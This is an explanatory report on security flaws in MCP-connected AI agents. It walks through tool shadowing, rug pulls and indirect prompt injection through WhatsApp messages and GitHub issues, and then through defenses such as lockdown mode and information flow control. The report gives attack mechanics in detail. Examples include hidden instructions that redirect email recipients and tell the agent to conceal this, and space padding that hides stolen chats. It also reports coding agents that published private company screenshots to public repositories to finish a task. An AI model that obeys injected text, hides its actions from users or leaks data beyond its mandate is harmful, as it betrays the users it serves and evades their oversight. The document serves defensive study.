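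According to its documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* checks a server on connection and again whenever the server notifies it that its tools have changed. It compares the meaning of the configuration rather than the exact characters, so reordering the tools does not raise an alarm. It also identifies a server by its launch command or web address rather than by its name in the client's settings, which avoids the mistake in Cursor. But it cannot help if an attacker rewrites the settings so that the client no longer launches it, which the Cursor flaw allowed.

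Both programs have to connect to a server to read its descriptions, which for a local server means running its code before anyone has reviewed them. Neither compares the server's code with an earlier version, so neither would have detected the change to postmark-mcp, which left the descriptions the same. Snyk still recommended MCP-Scan in its article on the package, as a precaution against other attacks.

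### Honest changes and tired reviewers

A fingerprint cannot distinguish an attack from a correction. In the weather example, adding a sentence that says temperatures are in Celsius would trigger the same warning as adding the sentence about the user's email.

Legitimate changes are common. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools a server originally offered and removed another 22.1%. Among servers published on npm, the most common changes were edited tool descriptions and new tools, both of which would be flagged by a pin that covers the whole configuration.

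The figures cover each server's whole history, so they do not show how many warnings a user would receive in a month. They also come from servers the researchers could still run, after they had discarded almost two thirds of the downloaded packages.

Telling users about an honest change can be useful for reasons other than security. Liu and colleagues also had a language model update 123 servers, imitating real developers. With the updated servers, GPT-5.4 performed 13.7% worse on its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed 14.4% worse. A user whose agent suddenly performs worse may want to know that its tools have changed.

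Trail of Bits expects that users who see too many warnings will overlook signs of an attack or stop using the protection, and it advises organizations with frequently updated servers to have security engineers review the changes. An attacker can also evade a reviewer who looks only at the latest edit. *MCP-38* describes gradual drift, in which a series of small changes, none of them alarming, turns a harmless tool into a malicious one. Comparing each new version with the one the user first approved, as well as with the previous one, would make this drift easier to see.

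## Tool shadowing and the WhatsApp demonstrations

A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses a tool that belongs to a different server. Invariant Labs named this "tool shadowing" and demonstrated it with an email tool in its notice of 1 April 2025. Six days later it used the same method against WhatsApp. Neither attack required the agent to call the attacker's tool.

### How one server's text reaches another server's tool

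Suppose a user connects a mail server, whose `send_email` tool takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and a calculator server from a developer they know nothing about. The client requests each server's tool list and puts both lists into the model's context. When the user asks the agent to write to Anna, the model fills in the recipient field based on everything in the context, including the request and both tools' descriptions. A sentence in the calculator's description about how to address emails can therefore change the address.

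The model may well be able to identify the calculator as the source of the sentence. But tool descriptions sometimes legitimately mention other tools, for example to specify which one to call first, so a reference to `send_email` doesn't prove an attack.

MCP gives each server its own connection, but the servers share a context. Trail of Bits pointed out that a malicious server therefore needs no direct channel to the others, because it can instruct the model "to act as a message relay and execution proxy". In the Hacker News thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant also attributed the problem to the shared context. He thought that isolating the server programs from each other would not solve it, and that package managers should vet local servers.

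### The email experiment

Invariant connected Cursor to two servers. One stood in for a trusted service and offered a tool for sending email. The other offered the bogus adding tool from the first experiment, with a new hidden block in its description. The block described a false side effect on the email tool. To prevent a technical problem with forwarding, the model supposedly had to send every email to one address, which was the attacker's, and put the real recipient's address in the body. Otherwise, according to the block, there would be a crash and all data would be lost. The block also included an instruction not to mention any of this to the user.

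The agent sent the user's emails to the attacker even when the user had explicitly named another recipient. It did not mention the change in the conversation, so the user could have found the wrong address only by checking the arguments of the tool call.

The SSH key theft had depended on the adding tool's text input, `sidenote`, to carry the stolen data. The tool still had that input in the email experiment, but the attack instead used the recipient field of the trusted tool, which every email tool needs. A reviewer who rejected every tool with a suspicious input would have stopped the first experiment but missed a shadowing tool with no inputs.

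The cover story may also have had a practical use, since an attacker who had the intended address in the body could forward each message, and the user would keep getting replies and have no reason to be suspicious. *MCP-38* lists a variant that needs no forwarding, in which the description makes the agent add a blind copy to emails that otherwise go to the right person. With shadowing, the extra address would appear in the call itself, where a client could display it, whereas the postmark-mcp package added its blind copy in the server's code after the model had made the call.

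Invariant's evidence was one session in one client. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) tested almost the same attack on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. They ran it five times for each combination of client and model, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that Claude Desktop offered only the Claude model. The redirection worked in most settings in the first three clients, with one failure, for GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call with a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy, and sometimes displayed the message but made the call anyway. Li and Gao used the five runs to show that the attack was feasible and did not claim to have measured its success rate. They also found that every client except Cline collapsed the details of calls by default, so the user saw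 only a confirmation that the agent had sent an email.

Invariant listed other uses of shadowing that it did not demonstrate in the notice. A malicious server could get the agent to send it another server's credentials, or override the rules a trusted server had set for using its tools.

### Two tools with the same name

Invariant's term "shadowing" is easy to misread because programmers already use the word for a variable that hides another of the same name. Elena Cross's summary, which Willison quoted on 9 April, does not settle the meaning either, since it describes a malicious server that can "override or intercept calls made to a trusted one". In Invariant's email experiment, the attacker did not intercept the call, which reached the right tool on the right server but contained the wrong address.

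Name collisions can let an attacker intercept tool calls. The survey *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) described this risk shortly before Invariant's notice. An attacker can give a server a misleading name, such as `mcp-github` in imitation of `github-mcp`, and wait for users to install the wrong one. An attacker can also offer a tool called `send_email` beside a legitimate tool of the same name. If the client runs the attacker's version, the message goes to the attacker and the real mail server never receives the call.

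Li and Gao later found that Cursor could confuse tools in this way. They connected it to two servers that each had a `send_email` tool. Cursor prefixed each tool with its server's name so the model could distinguish them, but logs of the exchange with the model showed that Cursor ignored the prefix when it made the call. It always ran the tool that came first in its list, which followed the order of the servers in the settings file. The user's message could therefore go to the wrong server even when the model chose the right tool.

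Training the model would not fix that fault, because the model made no mistake. Cursor's developers could fix it with ordinary code that respects the prefix. In shadowing by description, the model does make the mistake, and unique names do not help. They may even help the attacker refer to the target precisely. The hidden text in the email experiment used Cursor's own prefixed name for the mail tool.

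Between these two cases are descriptions that lead the model to call the malicious tool. Hou and colleagues found that a client was more likely to select a tool if its description said it should have priority, even if the tool did the job worse. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, April 2025) studied a related trick in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. One target was a YouTube search tool that takes its input as a comma-separated list. The researchers wrote a malicious tool, presented as a way to prepare such lists, and agents called it just before the search. The malicious tool could then record the query or change it. In the researchers' example, it changed a search about a presidential candidate into a search for that candidate's scandals. An automated test of 66 real tools from the two frameworks found that at least 75% were open to this kind of hijacking.

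The experiments did not involve MCP servers, and they support Willison's view that the weakness comes from giving a model tools and untrusted text, whatever the protocol. Unlike shadowing, the attacks they tested require the agent to call the malicious tool, so the call appears in the log, where the user can find it. Later, *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) listed tool shadowing, overlapping functions and manipulation of the model's preference between tools as separate attacks, and *MCPSecBench* (2025) distinguished shadowing from squatting on a tool's name.

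### The fact of the day

On 7 April, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. It targeted an agent in Cursor with access to whatsapp-mcp, a server that lets an agent read and send messages through a personal WhatsApp account. The agent was also connected to a second server, which the attacker controlled.

The attacker's server offered one tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`, which took no input and returned trivia. On the first launch its description was one accurate line, so a user who read it at installation would have seen nothing wrong. On the second launch the server returned a different description under the same name. Invariant wrote that clients did not notify users of such changes. A client that pinned descriptions would have blocked this one.

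The new description contained instructions only for WhatsApp. The agent was to send every message to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy that would forward it to the real recipient, whose details belonged in the text. The agent was also to attach the result of any earlier call to `list_chats`, which returns the user's chats, as supposed proof of identity. It was to put a long run of spaces between the user's own words and the rest. As in the email experiment, the description also contained a threat of a crash and an instruction to keep quiet.

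In an attack, the user might first ask the agent to check for new messages. The agent calls `list_chats`, which places the chats in its context. The user then asks it to say hi to a friend. The agent proposes a call to `send_message` with the attacker's number as the recipient and a text that begins with "Hi" and ends, far to the right, with the list of chats. The user approves the call, and whatsapp-mcp sends the message.

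Invariant reported that it could easily extract the user's entire chat history "when in context". The history had to be in context because the instruction was to reuse an earlier result, so the attacker received whatever the agent had already fetched. An agent that had not listed any chats in that session would have had nothing to attach.

The data left as an ordinary WhatsApp message from the user's own account. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, but this did not prevent the attack, because the agent works with the readable text at the user's end and the attacker was the recipient of the new message. A company that monitored its network for connections to unknown machines would have noticed little, because the attacker's server did not have to receive anything. The server could also limit the attack to a short period or to particular users, which would make it harder to trace.

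### What the user saw

Cursor displayed the call in a dialog and asked for confirmation before sending the message. Invariant considered the dialog misleading in two ways. It showed the recipient as a bare phone number, and people who rely on their contact list seldom know their friends' numbers by heart. The message field also seemed to contain only "Hi", because the spaces pushed the stolen text past the edge of the window and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more.

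In the SSH key experiment, the dialog had left out part of the input. This time it contained the whole input, but users had to scroll right to see all of it. A client could therefore follow the specification's advice to show users the inputs of a call and still mislead them about it.

Willison urged client developers not to hide horizontal scrollbars. A dialog could also wrap long lines and show either the contact's name beside the number or a warning that the number is not among the user's contacts. The warning would be more robust because it would still work if the attacker had the model encode the stolen text.

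### Why a sandbox would not have helped

Security engineers often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach. Invariant dismissed sandboxing as a defense against this attack, arguing that the attack relies solely on the agent's tendency to follow instructions. The malicious server only had to return a list of tools, which any MCP server must be able to do. whatsapp-mcp read the chats and sent the message, using access the user had given it for those purposes. A sandbox strict enough to prevent the theft would also have prevented whatsapp-mcp from sending messages.

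Invariant's recommendation of stricter control over data moving between servers also has to be read broadly to cover this attack. The stolen chats came from one WhatsApp tool and left through another on the same server. Only the attacker's instruction crossed between servers, inside a tool description. A rule against passing one server's results to another would have let the message through. To stop it, the rule would have had to keep the attacker's description away from the WhatsApp tools, or check the recipient in the call against the person the user had named.

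The simplest version of the first approach is to keep a server with access to private messages out of any session that includes unvetted servers. The drawback is that the agent can no longer combine their tools, and combining tools is much of the reason for using MCP.

### An attack with no malicious server

In his post of 9 April, Willison asked what would happen if someone sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the agent. The same day, Invariant added a second experiment to its own post that tested this. The attacker controlled no server and needed only the victim's phone number. The agent, again in Cursor, was connected to whatsapp-mcp, and when it called `list_chats`, the model received the attacker's message as part of the result.

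The text from the first experiment did not work when Invariant sent it as a message, so the company adapted it. The `list_chats` tool returns records with fields such as the last message and its sender, and the attacker's text arrives inside one of those fields. Invariant therefore began the message with characters that imitate the end of a record, so that the instructions after them seemed to be outside any message.

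Invariant compared this to early attacks on databases through SQL, the language programs use to query them. In those attacks, the attacker types a quotation mark into a form to end the text field early, and the database treats the remaining characters as part of the command. Escaping the quotation mark reliably prevents this in a database, but a language model has no equivalent safeguard, so the imitation only has to look convincing.

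The rest of the message resembled the earlier description, with the false proxy number and the run of spaces, but it asked for the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts, under the pretence that they served as a verification code. The agent complied the next time it sent a message. The attacker obtained contacts, which was less than in the first experiment, but this attack is much easier to start because the victim does not have to install anything.

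Invariant found this route slightly harder and offered two possible reasons. Some developers train models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which instructions from more trusted sources take precedence, and a model trained this way might give a tool's result less authority than its description. Results might also be less prominent in the context. The message seems to have been written to address the second problem, because it asked the model to move the text to the end of the context while reasoning and to treat it as an important memory. Invariant called this a hypothesis and tested neither explanation.

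Li and Gao's measurements suggest that Invariant's expectation does not hold as a general rule. They compared poisoned descriptions with poisoned results, which were false error messages about a missing required input. Across thirty combinations of client, model and type of attack, the error messages succeeded more often than the descriptions in eleven, less often in three and equally often in sixteen. The average success rates were 88% for error messages and 75% for descriptions. These figures are rough, since there were only five runs per combination.

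This may be because Li and Gao's error message came from the tool the agent had just called and concerned the user's task, so acting on it made sense as part of that task. Invariant's text was one chat message among others and was unrelated to the user's request. How well the injected text fits the task may therefore matter more than whether it arrives in a tool's description or its result.

Later reports describe attacks through messages on other systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns an MCP server for the workplace chat service Slack that Anthropic built but no longer maintains. Untrusted text can lead an agent to post a message containing a link whose address includes private data. Slack then fetches the link automatically to create a preview, which sends the data to the attacker's website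 without anyone clicking. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. Checking the recipient would have exposed the WhatsApp attack but does not help here, because the message can go to an ordinary channel. Harvey's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (June 2026) describes work by SafeBreach Labs in which Google's assistant Gemini reads a WhatsApp notification and follows instructions hidden in the message.

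Messaging tools are especially exposed to this kind of attack. Willison warned against mixing private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and a server like whatsapp-mcp provides all three by itself.

### How exposure grows with the number of servers

If a user connects n servers to one client, the text of each can influence how the agent uses the other n − 1, which gives n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The order matters because a calculator that changes how the agent sends mail is a different danger from a mail server that changes how it calculates. MCP made it easy to add servers, but each new server adds more pairs than the last. Two servers give 2 pairs, five give 20 and ten give 90.

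The count is an upper limit on the routes between servers. Usually far fewer are dangerous, because a pair matters only if the first server is malicious or compromised. With one such server among ten, nine of the 90 pairs are dangerous. If each server independently had a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance of having at least one would be about 2% with two servers, 5% with five and 10% with ten, which is nearly proportional to the number of servers. The formula also doesn't include what a malicious server can reach, though access to a bank account is more useful to an attacker than access to a weather forecast, or whether the model obeys the text or the client stops the call.

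Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how adding servers affects the success of attacks. When an attacker controlled one of the agent's servers, attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. From two servers to five, the number of server pairs rises tenfold, but the success rate rose by only about a third.

The same authors tested barriers between servers. With no barrier, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and the agent completed 94.2% of its tasks. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's consent reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2%. Requiring the user to approve each flow between servers reduced it to 31.7%, and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. Banning all flows between servers reduced it to 8.7%, but the agent then completed only 61.8% of its tasks.

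These results need caution because Maloyan and Namiot built the test system themselves and used it to argue for their own extension to the protocol. At one point they credit the extension with the 8.7% figure, but its default setting requires the user's approval, and their table gives 31.7% for that setting. The models they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. The trade-off between security and usefulness is still plausible, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to take something from one server and use it with another.

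The formula also leaves out attacks that need only one server, for which it gives zero pairs. Invariant's first adding tool obtained an SSH key with no second server, by using Cursor's own ability to read files. The WhatsApp message of 9 April needed only whatsapp-mcp and a stranger who knew the user's number.

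## The GitHub private-repository leak

With the WhatsApp message of 9 April, Invariant Labs had attacked an agent without running its own server. Its third report, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, applied the same idea to software development. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner got an agent to copy private information to a public page, using GitHub's official MCP server and a message that anyone could have posted.

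### From a public issue to a public pull request

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a change. A pull request proposes a change to the project's files, which the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read the issues and pull requests in a public repository.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner created a demonstration account with one public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects and sensitive details about the supposed owner. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's server.

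Next, acting as the attacker, they opened an issue on the Pacman game. In it, they praised the project and wrote that it was a pity its author was so little known. To fix this, they asked the reader to read the README files (the introductory pages) of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to the game's README, and list the author's other projects there. They also claimed that the author did not care about privacy.

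The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. When the agent reached the planted one, it read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman game with what it had found. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the information never reached the README, because the owner would have had to accept the change. The attacker didn't need the change to be accepted, since anyone could read the pull request.

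The demonstration leaked no real person's data. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant assumed that the user had chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching. In a Hacker News discussion titled *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter n2d4 objected that the attack only works on someone who has switched off this protection despite a prominent warning. With confirmations on, the user could have stopped the agent when it opened the private repositories or when it proposed to publish the salary.

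Invariant wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" but gave no figures. Some later evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which saves a command to a settings file when a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again". The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of that file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The count covers a different product and doesn't show what proportion of users do this, but it makes Invariant's assumption look realistic for many developers.

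Invariant documented one session and gave no success rate. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner took the result as evidence that aligning a model is not enough to protect an agent, but one session cannot support a claim that broad.

### Trusted tools in a harmful order

The GitHub attack involved only GitHub's own server, whereas the tool-poisoning attacks required someone to install a malicious one. The server's tools worked as intended, fetching issues, reading files, and opening a pull request with the user's permissions. Pinning the tool descriptions would have found nothing, because none had changed, and a review of the server's code would have found no bug. Invariant called the problem architectural and wrote that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server.

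The GitHub report extended the WhatsApp result to an official, widely used product. In it, Invariant named the general pattern a toxic agent flow, defined as the use of indirect prompt injection to trigger a harmful sequence of tool calls. The harm depends on the order of the calls. If the agent had opened its pull request before reading the private repositories, the pull request would have contained nothing private. Each call could therefore pass a permission system that checks calls separately.

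Invariant said it had found the flow with an automated analyzer, which it was offering to early customers. Its post previews the analyzer but does not explain how the tool finds such flows, so outsiders cannot judge how many it would miss.

On the day of the report, Willison (2025) used a different name, the "lethal trifecta", in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. He explained it in full three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), writing that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally.

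All three were present in the demonstration. The private data was in the user's private repositories, which the server could read because it used the user's account. The untrusted content was the issue on the Pacman game. The data could leave through the pull request, which the agent could open on a public page.

GitHub's server provided all three by itself, as whatsapp-mcp had, so a user who connected only this server, and already trusted GitHub with their code, would still have been exposed.

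The trifecta is a set of abilities, so a user can check for it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a toxic agent flow is a sequence of actions. Invariant's term is also broader, since it covers flows in which an agent runs malicious code, which can do damage even if no private data leaves the machine.

GitHub issues are a particularly difficult source of untrusted text. A chat message that tells an assistant to change a recipient's address looks out of place, but an issue is supposed to ask for work on the project. A Hacker News commenter, nstart, pointed out that Microsoft was promoting GitHub's coding agent as a tool that would treat issues as instructions. A filter that removed every instruction from an issue would leave such an agent with nothing to do. Invariant's text resembled an ordinary request to improve a README and contained none of the crash threats the company had used in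 April.

### Whether the user granted too much access

Many programmers blamed the user. GitHub's server uses an access token, a string that grants a set of permissions on the user's account. One commenter, losvedir, pointed out that users can limit GitHub's fine-grained tokens to a single repository. With a token for only the Pacman game's repository, the agent would have found nothing private to publish, even if it had followed the instructions in the planted issue. Another commenter, kiitos, denied that there was an attacker, since the user had set up the access and asked the agent to read text from strangers.

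The second claim is weak. As raesene9 replied, the attacker is someone who can open an issue but is not allowed to see the private repositories, so this is another confused deputy problem. The user's request need not be reckless either. IanCal observed that asking for a summary of the day's bug reports would be enough to bring the attacker's text into the session.

The objection about the token is correct for this demonstration, because a narrow token removes the private data from the trifecta whatever the model does. Beurer-Kellner agreed in the thread that overly broad tokens were one of the issues, but replied that people want general agents they don't have to unlock for each repository, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model.

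That explains why users grant broad access, but a commenter called robertlagrant answered that the permissions were still the boundary, however inconvenient they were to set. The better reply is that some tasks need access to several repositories. A developer may keep a program in one repository and the library it depends on in another, and an agent that can see only one of them cannot trace a fault that runs through both. The user has to fix a token's scope in advance, but the access an agent needs changes with each task.

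GitHub's settings also made narrow tokens hard to use. A commenter called ljm could imagine someone giving up on the 20 to 30 separate permissions and creating a token that never expires and gives access to everything. TeMPOraL could not find a combination of checkboxes that would let a token cover his own repositories but hide the organizations he belonged to. Josh Mandel created a second GitHub account for Google's coding agent Jules, with access only to selected repositories. Another commenter then pointed him to a settings page he had missed, where he could have limited Jules to a list of repositories, the control that losvedir recommended.

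### One repository per session

Invariant proposed leaving the broad token in place and restricting what the agent could do with it during a session. It published an example rule for Guardrails, its own product, that allows an agent to work with only one repository per session. The rule reports a violation if two repository actions in a session name different repositories or owners.

In the demonstration, the agent first fetched the Pacman game's issues. The rule would then have stopped the agent from reading a file in a private repository, so the private text would never have entered the context. The user would still have received an answer about the open issues.

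The rule checks which repository a call names, so it could miss a search across the whole account that names none. An agent could use such a search to learn the titles of the user's private projects and then publish them. The leaked data included one such title, Jupiter Star. A complete rule would have to handle these searches separately.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose a company keeps its online shop and its payment code in separate private repositories, and a developer asks the agent to find out why refunds fail. The agent reads the bug report in the shop's repository and traces the error to a function in the payment code, but the rule stops it from opening that file, even though both repositories are private and the task doesn't require publishing anything. The developer can start a second session for the payment code, but that session has no information about the bug, so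 the developer has to copy the findings over. If the repair requires matching changes in both repositories, the agent cannot check one against the other.

Invariant wrote that the rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries", which is true if the boundary is a single repository. The rule is too strict for the refund bug because it applies regardless of whether a repository is public or which way the data moves.

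Commenters on Hacker News suggested rules that take this into account. Under btown's rule, a session becomes "tainted" when a tool reads private data, and from then on no tool may write to a public place. This would allow the refund task but block the pull request in Invariant's demonstration. Another commenter, miki123211, proposed limiting an agent to at most two parts of the trifecta per session. An agent that read a stranger's issue and then opened private files would lose most or all of its internet access until the user cleared the context.

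Both rules still block some legitimate work. For example, a developer might maintain a public library and use it in a private program. A stranger reports a bug in the library, the developer asks the agent to reproduce it in the private program, and the agent prepares a public fix. This task requires all three parts of the trifecta. A person has to check that the pull request contains the fix and nothing from the private program. AlexCoventry made a similar suggestion, that the agent's pull requests go through private review before publication.

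Programmers also disagreed about who should enforce such a rule. In kiitos's view, GitHub's server was at fault and should not allow an agent to mix public and private repositories. A commenter called michaelmior asked how the server could detect that separate tool calls were related. Invariant's rule suggests an answer, because it needs only a record of the calls in a session. But GitHub's server could record only the calls to its own tools. If the agent read a contract through a mail server and pasted it into a public issue, GitHub's server would receive one ordinary call.

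### GitHub's changes to its server

GitHub first added a check on outgoing data. In August 2025, it announced that the remote version of its MCP server would scan the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. The server blocks any call that contains a secret, though the user can normally choose to proceed. According to later GitHub documentation, the check also applies to private repositories covered by the company's Advanced Security product.

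Secret scanning would not have stopped Invariant's attack, because a salary, a plan to move abroad and the name of a project are private but are not credentials. GitHub warned in the announcement that the feature does not stop leaks of non-secret data. The scanner helps when an attacker gets the agent to post a key that gives access to something else.

In December 2025 GitHub made two changes to how its server handles untrusted text. The first, which was on by default, removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and parts of code blocks that a browser does not display from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. A maintainer who reads an issue on the website can therefore be more confident that the model receives the same words. Invariant's issue was written in visible text, so this cleaning would not have changed it.

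The second change is an optional lockdown mode. In public repositories, it lets through only content from people with push access, or permission to change the repository's files directly. If an outsider wrote an issue or pull request, the tool that reads it returns an error, and the server drops outsiders' comments from discussions. Someone had proposed such a filter around the time of Invariant's report, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea interesting but crude, because it would probably hide many useful contributions.

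Lockdown mode is aimed at Invariant's attack, because a stranger who can only open issues has no push access. GitHub's announcement named the tools that read a single issue or pull request but not the one that lists a repository's issues. The omission matters because Invariant's agent had worked through such a list. GitHub's later documentation describes the filter more broadly, as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

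The same documentation lists tasks for which a team may reasonably turn lockdown mode off, including sorting incoming issues, planning work from them and detecting spam. These tasks require the agent to read what strangers write, as did the request in Invariant's demonstration to look at a public project's open issues. Lockdown mode would have protected the user from the attacker, but it would also have hidden any real bug reports from outsiders.

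The filter also goes by who posted the text, who may not be the person who wrote it. If a colleague pastes a customer's email into an issue, the server treats the email as the colleague's own words. The filter does not cover web pages or text from other servers.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a further restriction, found in an August 2026 test. A developer tried to read two issues in the repository of GitHub's own MCP server, one by an outsider and one by someone who probably had push access. Lockdown mode blocked both with the same error because the developer's token did not allow the server to look up the issue writers' permissions. The test shows that the server refuses content when it cannot check who wrote it, which is the safe choice, but not whether it can distinguish a maintainer from an outsider. The developer concluded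 that the mode suits people protecting repositories they work on and is of little use for reading other people's.

### Errors in lockdown mode

This kind of filter depends on correct information about who has push access, and the code that supplied it had errors. The security company Aikido lists a flaw in the permission check that could let malicious users get past the filter. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.0.3.

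In June 2026 GitHub published another vulnerability, CVE-2026-48529, which affected servers that several people use over the web with lockdown mode switched on. To decide whether an author is trustworthy, the server queries GitHub about the repository and the author's rights in it. According to the copy of GitHub's advisory in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server created a single object for these queries when the first user connected and stored that user's credentials in it. Every later user shared the object, so the server kept using the first user's credentials for its queries.

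A repository lookup can return different results for different users, but the server used the first user's results when deciding what a second user's agent could read. If the first user could not see a private repository that the second could, the server could wrongly classify an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model. If the first user's token expired, the lookups failed for everyone, and according to GitHub, lockdown protection was broken until someone restarted the server.

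The flaw existed from version 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) rates it medium, at 6.0 out of 10. The flaw weakened the barrier against untrusted text, but to steal private data an attacker would still have needed wording that the model followed and an agent with access to that data.

The table sets GitHub's measures, and the narrow token that losvedir recommended, against the trifecta.

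| Measure | Part it addresses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository | Private data | Theft of that repository's contents, or of data from other servers |
| Secret scanning | Way out | Publishing private text that contains no credential |
| Removal of hidden text | Untrusted text | Instructions in plain view, like Invariant's |
| Lockdown mode | Untrusted text | Instructions in trusted authors' posts, on web pages or from other servers |
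| Read-only mode | Way out | Sending data through another tool in the session |

GitHub's guide to the server describes a read-only mode, in which an agent can read issues, pull requests and code but cannot push changes. This mode would have prevented the leak in the demonstration. The agent could still have described the open issues but not fixed them.

### Labels that follow the data

None of these measures checks whether text from a private repository is about to enter a public one. GitHub has designed a system that could, for Agentic Workflows, a feature released in February 2026 in which an agent carries out routine work on a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains the underlying method, decentralized information flow control. Every piece of data and every agent carries a set of secrecy tags, which show where data came from.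 Write S(x) for the set of tags on x. The rules are then:

- An agent may read an item only if S(item) ⊆ S(agent).
- An agent may write to a place only if S(agent) ⊆ S(place).

Under this system, the private repository in Invariant's demonstration has its own tag, and the public Pacman game has none. The agent must carry the private repository's tag to read it. The agent's set of tags is then no longer contained in the game's empty set, so the system refuses the pull request. It does so whether or not the model has obeyed the planted issue, because the check compares tags and ignores the text.

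The rules are strict enough to hinder the refund repair too. An agent with tags for both the shop and the payment code could read both repositories but write to neither, because each repository has only its own tag. This restriction exists because some people with access to the shop may have no right to see the payment code. The company would have to label the two repositories as one group before the agent could repair the bug.

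GitHub Next does not yet enforce the secrecy rules. It wrote that the system labels and tracks data from private repositories but cannot prevent leaks across repositories. The system does enforce a second set of labels, for integrity, which rate how far to trust content. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from members and collaborators, then content from outside contributors. A maintainer sets the lowest level the agent may see, and can raise a stranger's issue to the approved level by adding a label or an emoji reaction. This is more flexible than lockdown mode, because a person can vet a useful bug report and then let the agent work on it, but it still addresses only the untrusted text.

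### Later leaks on GitHub

The security company Noma found that Agentic Workflows itself lacked the protection. Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) describes an attack that, like Invariant's, began with an issue in a public repository. Noma had set up a workflow that reads an issue when someone assigns it and posts a comment in reply. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the workflow also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma disguised the issue as a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted it in a public comment.

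GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma bypassed them by adding the word "additionally" to its instructions. The attack also required less from the victim than Invariant's did. GitHub's automation assigned the issue to the agent, so nobody had to ask the agent to read it, and the agent could post the public comment without an approval prompt.

The argument about permissions also returned. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats the case as a misconfiguration. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi attributes it to the lethal trifecta and a mismatch between the agent's broad permissions and the public source of its inputs. These explanations are compatible because the broad access supplies the private data. Forkast reports that GitHub's recommendations include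 limiting an agent's token to a single repository, as losvedir had advised fourteen months earlier. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma had proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one.

In September 2026 another company, Glow Labs, described leaks that involved no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that developers at more than 300 organizations had asked coding agents to prove that a user interface change worked. The agents took screenshots but could not attach them to a pull request, because GitHub accepts image uploads there only through a browser. Some agents got around this by posting the images in public repositories. One created a public repository in an employee's personal account and put a utility company's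 billing records in it.

This is a problem for the rule of at most two parts, which allows an agent to have both private data and a way to send it out if no attacker can get text into the session. The rule works against theft, but these agents published private data without any instruction from an attacker, because that was the easiest way to finish the task. GitHub's MCP server would have been a poor place to stop them, since they worked from the command line and 93% of cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. Glow Labs recommends that a company's security team, not each developer, decide whether agents may work unattended.

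## How often models obey poisoned tools

Invariant Labs' demonstrations showed that these attacks can work, but not how often, because each consisted of one or a few sessions that the company chose to publish. Measuring a success rate, the share of attacks in which a model carries out the harmful action, requires many attacks against many models. Several research groups have measured such rates since August 2025, with results from below 1% to above 80%. Much of this range comes from differences between the models, but the groups also used different attacks and definitions of success.

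### Twenty model settings in August 2025

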